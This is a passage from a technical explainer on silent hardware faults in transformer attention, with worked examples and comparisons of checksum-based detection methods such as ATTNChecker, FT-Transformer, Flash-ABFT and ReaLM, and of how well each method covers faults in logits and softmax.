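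Sun and colleagues also discuss another explanation, which involves NaN. Many query and key components lie between 1 and 2 in absolute value, where flipping the top exponent bit gives NaN. The NaN spreads through the row to the output projection, where FT2 replaces it with zeros. The residual addition then leaves the token with the vector it had before attention. If the NaN is in a key, however, it stays in the KV cache, so the attention block in that layer would add nothing to any later token's vector. FT2 can't correct a row in which the wrong key dominates, because the head's output has a normal size.

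### Eight-bit arithmetic

Integer formats limit errors in a similar way. If each key component is stored as an 8-bit integer covering the range from −4 to 4, flipping the top bit changes the component by 4, which shifts the logit by 0.25 for a query component of 0.5 and D = 64. The scale factor that converts the integers back to ordinary numbers is the weak point because it is usually a floating-point number. A flip in its top exponent bit can make every component it covers thousands of times larger.

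*Not All Errors Are Equal* describes a test that used 8-bit arithmetic only in the down projection of Phi-3.5-mini's feed-forward block, which had been the most vulnerable part. The faults occurred while the model was computing the answer token.

| Test | Down projection | Accuracy without faults | Accuracy with one fault per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 16-bit | 84.00% | 79.35% |
| BoolQ | 8-bit | 82.93% | 81.74% |
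| ARC | 16-bit | 85.20% | 81.76% |
| ARC | 8-bit | 84.39% | 83.01% |

On BoolQ, the change raises accuracy by 2.39 points when a fault occurs and lowers it by 1.07 points when none does. It therefore raises average accuracy only if more than 31% of runs contain a fault, or 39% on ARC. ByteDance and Meta report fault rates far below these thresholds. A better quantisation method might reduce the loss in fault-free runs. The test also provides little evidence about corrupted logits, because attention stayed in 16 bits.

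The same paper found that longer prompts can improve accuracy under faults. With ten worked examples in the prompt instead of none, Phi's accuracy on ARC under faults rose from 78.46% to 81.76%, while its accuracy without faults stayed fairly stable. But too many examples can lower accuracy, and each one makes the prompt slower to process.

### Training a model to tolerate faults

McCourt and colleagues accept that errors will occur, but keep them mild and train the model to tolerate them. Their simulated chip saves energy by running at a voltage too low for reliable arithmetic. For each block of four products, it tracks the numbers' remainders after division by a small base and checks that they agree with the running sum. If they don't, the chip discards the block and continues from the previous sum. Detecting an error this way takes much less circuitry than correcting it.

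In an attention logit, a dropped block is equivalent to setting four components of the key to zero. The logit changes by

d = −(q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ + q₃k₃ + q₄k₄) / √D

The heads in these models have 32 components, so each logit is the sum of eight blocks. If a logit of 10 comes equally from all eight, dropping one block lowers it by 1.25 and multiplies the key's odds by 0.29. If the products are about 1 in size with random signs, the error is typically about 0.35. Dropping a block changes the logit only by that block's contribution, whereas an arbitrary error can turn one product into 10³⁸.

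A dropped block can still let the wrong key dominate if large products were cancelling each other. For example, losing a block that contributes −8 to a logit raises the logit by 8. Many blocks can also fail at once. If 1% of blocks fail independently, about 8% of logits lose at least one block. At 20%, the highest failure rate in the study, about 83% do.

McCourt and colleagues trained thousands of models with up to 930 million parameters, each at a fixed fault rate. They measured each model's capacity as the size of a model that performs equally well when trained and run without faults. Models trained with faults lost almost no capacity until the fault rate during use exceeded the rate during training. Models trained without faults had no such tolerance, and at high enough fault rates, those trained on more text performed worse than those trained on less.

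A model that learns to tolerate faults by training with them needs more training text and has less capacity than a fault-free model of the same size. As models grow, the share of capacity that remains shrinks at first, then recovers beyond a certain size. McCourt and colleagues conjecture that this share stays above zero in arbitrarily large models if the fault rate is low enough. They estimate that testing this at around 100 billion parameters would take about 100 million GPU-hours.

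The simulated faults affected only the large matrix products, not softmax, normalisation or the residual additions, so the results don't cover a wrong exponential or row maximum. The results also depend on the chip's check, which would set a key component of 49,152 to zero. An ordinary GPU would leave that value in place, and a model trained to tolerate a few missing products hasn't been trained to handle a key that takes most of a row's attention weight.

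## Detecting and correcting faults with checksums

Limiting the size of values reduces the damage from a fault, but it doesn't show which number is wrong or restore the correct one. Checksums can do both for matrix products, which make up nearly all the arithmetic in attention, including the calculation of the logits. Softmax needs a different kind of check. Designers have found several ways to check it, but each leaves some faults undetected.

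### A worked example

Take the queries (1, 1) and (2, 1) and the keys (1, 0), (1, −1) and (0, 2), and ignore the division by √D. The first query's logits are 1, 0 and 2, the same row as before. Checksum protection, also known as algorithm-based fault tolerance or ABFT, works as follows:

1. Add up the keys, which gives (2, 1). This is the plain checksum.
2. Multiply each key by its position (1, 2 or 3) and add up the results, which gives (3, 4). This is the weighted checksum.
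3. Treat both checksums as extra keys. The first query's products with them are 3 and 7.
4. Compare these with the finished row. Its logits should add up to 3, and its position-weighted logits to 7.

Suppose a fault changes the second logit from 0 to 8.

| | Plain sum | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from the checksums | 3 | 7 |
| Computed from the row 1, 8, 2 | 11 | 23 |
| Difference | 8 | 16 |

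The plain difference, 8, is the size of the error. Dividing the weighted difference, 16, by 8 gives the error's position, 2, so subtracting 8 from the second logit repairs the row. The method works because a dot product is linear, so the query's dot products with the three keys must add up to its dot product with the sum of the keys.

Two errors in one row can make the correction fail. If the first and third logits are each too high by 4, the differences are again 8 and 16, and the program subtracts 8 from the second logit, even though that logit was correct. Most designs therefore assume at most one error per sum.

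A checksum also can't detect an error that was already in the keys when the program added them up. None of the four designs below protects a key that changes in the KV cache before attention reads it. To catch such errors, the program could store a running sum of the keys alongside the cache and update it with each new token. This would also reduce the work of checking during decoding, when a single query is multiplied by all the keys and adding up the keys takes about as much work as computing the logits.

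### Why softmax breaks the method

A checksum of the logits does not determine the sum of their exponentials, because the exponential is not linear. For example, the exponentials of 1, 0 and 2 add up to 11.1, but the exponential of their sum is 20.1.

The weights also have a known sum, 1, but checking it misses the most important fault, a corrupted logit. If a fault changes the second logit to 3,072, the weights become 0, 1 and 0, which still sum to 1. The check can catch an error in the final division, but softmax produces weights that sum to 1 from any finite logits, including wrong ones.

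The conventional protection that Dai and colleagues describe combines this check with computing the exponentials twice. Computing them twice can reveal a fault inside softmax but not a wrong logit, because both runs start from the same logits, so the logits need their own check before softmax.

### Checking between the operations

ATTNChecker, which Liang and colleagues built for training, checks the matrix products before and after softmax. It divides attention into three sections and runs a check at the end of each. The first section runs from the token vectors to the logits, the second covers the values and their weighted sum, and the third is the output projection.

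In the first section, the program adds up the token vectors and multiplies these sums by the same matrices that produce the queries and keys. Because the checksum of the keys is computed independently of the keys, a fault in computing a key causes a mismatch. A wrong key corrupts one logit in every row, so the program can repair each row separately. A wrong query corrupts a whole row but only one logit in each column, so the program uses column sums. The program has to check for errors before softmax, because softmax would spread a column of errors over a whole block, which the checksums could not correct.

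Ordinary checksums fail on INF and NaN. If a logit is INF, both differences are infinite and their ratio is NaN, which gives no position. ATTNChecker handles these cases separately:

- If the plain difference is finite, it divides as usual. If the weighted difference has overflowed, it looks for the largest value in the row or column instead.
- If the plain difference is INF, it looks for the largest value.
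- If the plain difference is NaN, it also looks for a NaN.
- If it finds more than one extreme value, it stops and tries the sums in the other direction.

To replace an infinite or NaN logit, the program subtracts the other logits from the plain checksum. It must do the same for very large finite errors. Suppose the third logit changes from 2 to 10¹⁰. Neighbouring float32 numbers are about 1,000 apart at that size, so the measured difference rounds to 10¹⁰, and subtracting it from the faulty logit gives 0 instead of 2. Subtracting the other two logits from the checksum gives the correct value, 3 − 1 − 0 = 2.

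When Liang and colleagues repeated their fault-injection tests with ATTNChecker switched on, it detected and corrected every extreme error. On average, it added 11% to the running time of attention and 7% to that of a training step. Repairs added at most another 3.9%, whereas reloading a saved copy of the model and repeating the step added more than 200%. If faults are rare, the program can skip the checks on some attention steps. With assumed rates of 13 to 20 errors per 10²⁵ operations, this reduced the training overhead to between 0 and 3.6%.

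The tests injected no faults into softmax, so the perfect score does not cover it. ATTNChecker computes the checksums of the attention weights after softmax, so a wrong exponential produces a wrong weight with a matching checksum. Matrix products account for more than 99% of attention's arithmetic in the four models, so random computing faults should rarely occur in softmax. A bigger practical limitation is that ATTNChecker checks the full table of logits, which a fused attention kernel never stores.

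### Carrying a checksum through the exponential

Dai and colleagues' fused kernel uses the fact that adding logits corresponds to multiplying their exponentials. In the example, the row maximum is 2, and the exponentials after subtracting it are 0.368, 0.135 and 1, with a product of 0.0498. The checksum of the logits is 3. Subtracting the maximum once for each key gives 3 − 3 × 2 = −3, and exp(−3) is also 0.0498. Comparing these two values checks the logits, the subtraction and the exponentials together.

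The kernel adds up every eighth key, which gives eight separate checksums per block. This matches how the GPU distributes a matrix among its threads, so each thread can add up its own numbers without exchanging data. It also lets the kernel correct several errors in a row if they fall into different sums. At a rate of one error per ten million bits, this design covered 92.5% of errors, compared with 48% for a single checksum.

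The kernel carries a second set of checksums along with the values through the weighted sum, the rescaling and the final division, then compares it with the output. It checks only whether the sum of the exponentials is in range. If it isn't, the kernel replaces the sum with an estimate that includes just the largest exponential from each block. This works if a few keys hold most of the weight. But in a row of 1,024 equally weighted keys in blocks of 64, the estimate would be 16 instead of 1,024, and the output would be 64 times too large.

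The product test has a blind spot. The table applies the printed algorithm to the example row, with different faults in the second logit.

| Second logit | Row maximum | Product of the exponentials | Prediction from the checksum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 2 | 0.0498 | 0.0498 | No alarm |
| 1 | 2 | 0.135 | 0.0498 | Alarm |
| −1,000 | 2 | 0 | 0.0498 | Alarm |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | No alarm |

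In the last row, the corrupted logit becomes the maximum. The other exponentials round to zero, and so does their product. The prediction is exp(3 − 3,000), which also rounds to zero. The two numbers agree even though the wrong key receives all of the row's attention weight.

The later checks also miss the error. The sum of the exponentials is 1, which is within the allowed range, and the output agrees with its checksum because both use the same wrong weights. Errors much smaller than 1,000 can also go undetected. With eight keys in a sum, both numbers round to zero in float32 once the corrupted logit is about 15 above the others.

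The paper describes an earlier check that would catch this fault. It compares the sum of the logits with their checksum before the exponential, and in this case the sum would be 1,003 instead of 3. But the printed algorithm for the faster version omits this comparison. It uses the logit checksums to predict the product and, if the product test flags an error, to make repairs. Restoring the comparison would let the faster version catch this fault, and the kernel already has the checksums it needs.

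The 13.9% average overhead is for the faster version, which, as printed, can miss a corrupted row. Its overhead was 15.3% in a medium-sized configuration and 12.5% in a large one, compared with 53% and 22.7% for the version that verifies the steps separately.

A wrong running maximum also goes undetected, because the kernel multiplies the output and its checksum by the same wrong factor. Checksums can also raise false alarms. At the best setting for the exponential check, Dai and colleagues detected about 97.2% of faults, with a false-alarm rate of 5.9%.

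### One check for the whole attention step

*Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) presents Flash-ABFT, a hardware design that adds a component to each value vector, equal to the sum of its other components. The chip averages this component with the same attention weights as the rest. It then needs only one comparison, between the averaged component and the sum of the output's other components, which should be equal.

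With the value vectors (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), the extra components are 1, 2 and 2. The correct weights give the output (0.910, 0.845), whose components add up to 1.755, and the weighted average of the extra components is also 1.755. If the second logit jumps to 3,072, the output becomes (0, 2), whose components add up to 2. The weighted average of the extra components also becomes 2, so the check passes despite the fault.

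A wrong logit thus affects both the result and its checksum. So does a wrong row maximum, exponential or sum, because the printed algorithm computes each once and uses it for both. Comparing the two can reveal errors in multiplying and adding up the values, but not errors in the weights.

This is hard to reconcile with the reported test results. Titopoulos and colleagues flipped random bits in the chip's registers, including those for the queries, row maxima and sums. They report that the check detected 96.9% to 98.9% of the faults and missed 0.3% to 0.5%. The rest were false alarms from faults in the checker itself. Queries occupy a large share of the registers, so the printed algorithm should have missed many more faults. The test may have compared the faulty output with a checksum from a fault-free run, which could explain the discrepancy, but the paper doesn't describe such a step.

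The check adds little chip area or energy use. The headline increases are 5.3% in area and less than 1.9% in energy, and the averages over the two designs tested are 4.55% and 1.53%, respectively. The energy figures exclude memory. The single checksum can't locate an error, so the chip would have to repeat the computation to correct it.

### Correcting only harmful errors

Repeating every faulty computation wastes energy if the model would have tolerated the error. ReaLM, by Xie and colleagues, is a design for chips that save energy by running at a low voltage, where errors are frequent. The chips use integer arithmetic, which has no rounding errors, so any checksum mismatch indicates a real fault.

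Xie and colleagues used their fault-injection results to decide which combinations of error size and number are harmful. On logarithmic scales, one boundary of the harmful region is a straight line,

log₂ f = a·log₂ M − b

where f is the number of errors, M is their total size, and a and b are fitted constants with a greater than 1. If all the errors are equally large, each has size M/f, so the boundary corresponds to a size of

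log₂(M/f) = b − (a − 1)·log₂ M

During use, the chip adds up the checksum differences to get M and calculates this size limit. It then counts the differences above the limit and repeats the matrix product at normal voltage only if the count exceeds a fitted number. The researchers chose the constants to allow perplexity to rise by 0.3 or accuracy to fall by 0.5%.

In OPT-1.3B, with the keys computed at 0.72 volts, the method reduced the increase in perplexity from 18.54 to 0.29 and used 23% less energy than earlier methods. The extra circuits increase area by 1.42% and power by 1.79%.

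For components that tolerate errors well, such as the logits, ReaLM ignores a small number of errors however large they are. A logit error of 3,000 can give one key all the attention weight in its row, but it counts as a single error, so the chip may leave it uncorrected. This is reasonable if the goal is good average perplexity at low energy, but not if every answer must be correct. ReaLM also doesn't cover decoding for one request at a time, which usually runs on a different part of the chip.

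### Setting the tolerance

In floating-point arithmetic, the two sides of a checksum differ slightly even without a fault, so the check needs a tolerance. For the logits, one way to choose it is to start from the attention weights:

1. Decide on the largest acceptable change in a weight, for example 0.05.
2. Multiply by 4. A logit error d changes the key's own weight by at most d/4, so errors of up to 0.2 are acceptable.
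3. Estimate how much rounding can change the checksum difference.
4. Set the tolerance between the rounding noise and 0.2. If the noise is larger than 0.2, add up fewer keys at a time or check the logits before rounding them.

For the third step, Gao, Hua and Chen (2026), in *V-ABFT*, derive a formula from the averages and spread of the numbers in the two matrices. If the components of the queries and keys average zero and have standard deviations σ_q and σ_k, the formula simplifies, after division by √D, to

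T = 2.5·e·√n·σ_q·σ_k

where n is the number of keys in the sum and e is the largest relative rounding error in the check. Gao and colleagues recommend an e of 0.008 for results already rounded to bfloat16 and about 0.000001 for results still in float32. The table shows T for standard deviations of 1.

| Keys in the sum | Check after rounding to bfloat16 | Check before rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.057 | 0.000007 |
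| 64 | 0.16 | 0.00002 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.00008 |
| 131,072 | 7.2 | 0.0009 |

All four sums easily meet the target of 0.2 before rounding, when a fused kernel usually has the logits in float32, but only the two shorter sums meet it after rounding. The actual method gives somewhat larger tolerances because it estimates the spread from the largest and smallest values.

Rounding the checksum to 16 bits can also add noise. If one component is 250 in each of 64 keys, it adds up to 16,000, where neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 64 apart. With a query component of 1 and D = 128, rounding can change the predicted sum by up to 2.8. Models with large outliers therefore need a more precise checksum.

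Dai and colleagues found by experiment that a tolerance of 0.48 worked best for the matrix products. With values below 0.4 the check raised false alarms, and with values above 0.5 it missed some errors. If this tolerance applies to the finished logits, a fault can change an attention weight by up to 0.12 without raising an alarm.

The classical tolerance comes from a worst-case bound on rounding in a dot product. The bound requires the number of products times the format's relative rounding error to be at most 0.01. For 4,096 products, this value is about 0.0005 in float32 but 32 in bfloat16. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) reports that the classical check raised false alarms on healthy machines in bfloat16 but none on the same machine in float32. Attention logits are easier to check because each is the sum of only 64 to 128 products, and GPUs usually add them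 in float32.

Another approach is to measure the noise and set the tolerance from it. In *Calibrating the Checksum*, Khosla (2026) recorded about 80 million checksum differences from 20,000 fault-free bfloat16 matrix products and extrapolated to a tolerance that should raise one false alarm per million products. With this tolerance, the check detected 76% of single flips in exponent bits, short of the 90% goal Khosla had set beforehand. It detected none of 600 faults in the lowest three fraction bits.

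The size of the tolerance explains both results. For these matrices, it corresponds to an error of about 13 in one element, while the typical element size is about 21. Flips in the lowest fraction bits change a number by at most about 3%. Each sum had 4,096 elements, so shorter sums would allow a finer check.

Gao and colleagues detected every flip in the top four exponent bits of bfloat16 and more than 99% in the fifth, but few in the lowest. They saw no false alarms in 100,000 trials per setting. The protected matrix products took 12% longer on average on a Huawei Ascend chip. Missing the smallest flips matters little for attention because they barely change a logit.

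The comparison also needs a separate test for INF and NaN. Any comparison with NaN is false, so a program that checks only whether the difference exceeds the tolerance lets NaN pass. Titopoulos and colleagues list NaN among the faults their checker missed. Khosla's first analysis counted such cases as undetected, which lowered the measured detection rate by up to 14 percentage points.

### Cheaper and partial checks

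A program can save time by protecting only the matrices where faults do the most harm. *Not All Errors Are Equal* proposes checksums for only the output projection and the down projection. In tests on four tasks, this prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss from injected faults while covering about 31% of the matrix work. The paper estimated the saving by counting operations rather than measuring running time. The method leaves the queries, keys, values and logits unprotected, so it wouldn't detect a row in which a corrupted key dominates.

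The same paper proposes generating the first token of an answer twice. After prefill, the model processes the last prompt token again, using the stored keys and values, and compares the two results. If they differ, the model starts over. This check caught 82.2% of the faults that would have lowered accuracy, and it increased the time to the first token by 3.37%. The check misses faults that corrupted the KV cache during prefill, because both attempts then use the same wrong keys or values. It also doesn't cover later tokens. A near-tie between two tokens could cause a false alarm if the second pass rounds differently, and starting over might produce the same mismatch.

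Another check that takes little computation uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which states that the magnitude of a dot product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. If a query and a key both have length 8 in a 64-component head, a logit of 3,072 is certainly wrong, but a wrong value of 7 would pass. *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that such bounds detected about as many faults as V-ABFT in the linear layers of ordinary language models, with much lower overhead. Those layers include the query and key projections but not the product that yields the logits.

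During training, a program can also track the largest logit. Altenbernd and colleagues found that it normally changes smoothly from step to step, so a sudden jump is a strong sign of corruption. An error of 3,072 would cause such a jump, but an error of 10 can dominate a row without causing a noticeable one.

Recomputing the queries and keys is more thorough but does not cover the attention logits and weights. In tests by Xia and colleagues, it detected every fault injected directly into the parts it covered. Faults in the logits and weights made up 29% of those that the complete detector missed.

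The table compares the main methods. For FT-Transformer and Flash-ABFT, the gaps are those of the printed algorithms.

| Method | What it covers | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATTNChecker | Errors in attention's matrix products, including INF and NaN | Faults inside softmax; keys already wrong in memory | 11% more time for attention, 7% for training |
| FT-Transformer | Matrix products and exponentials in a fused kernel | A huge logit that becomes the row maximum; a wrong running maximum | 13.9% more time for attention |
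| Flash-ABFT | The weighted sum of the values | Wrong logits, maxima, exponentials and sums; NaN | 5.3% more chip area, under 1.9% more energy |
| ReaLM | Harmful combinations of errors in integer matrix products | A few large errors in tolerant components; softmax; decoding for single requests | 1.42% more area, 1.79% more power, plus repeated work |
| Selective checksums | The output and down projections | Queries, keys, values, logits and softmax | Checks on about 31% of the matrix work |
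| Repeated first token | Faults that change the first token | A corrupted KV cache; later tokens | 3.37% more time to the first token |
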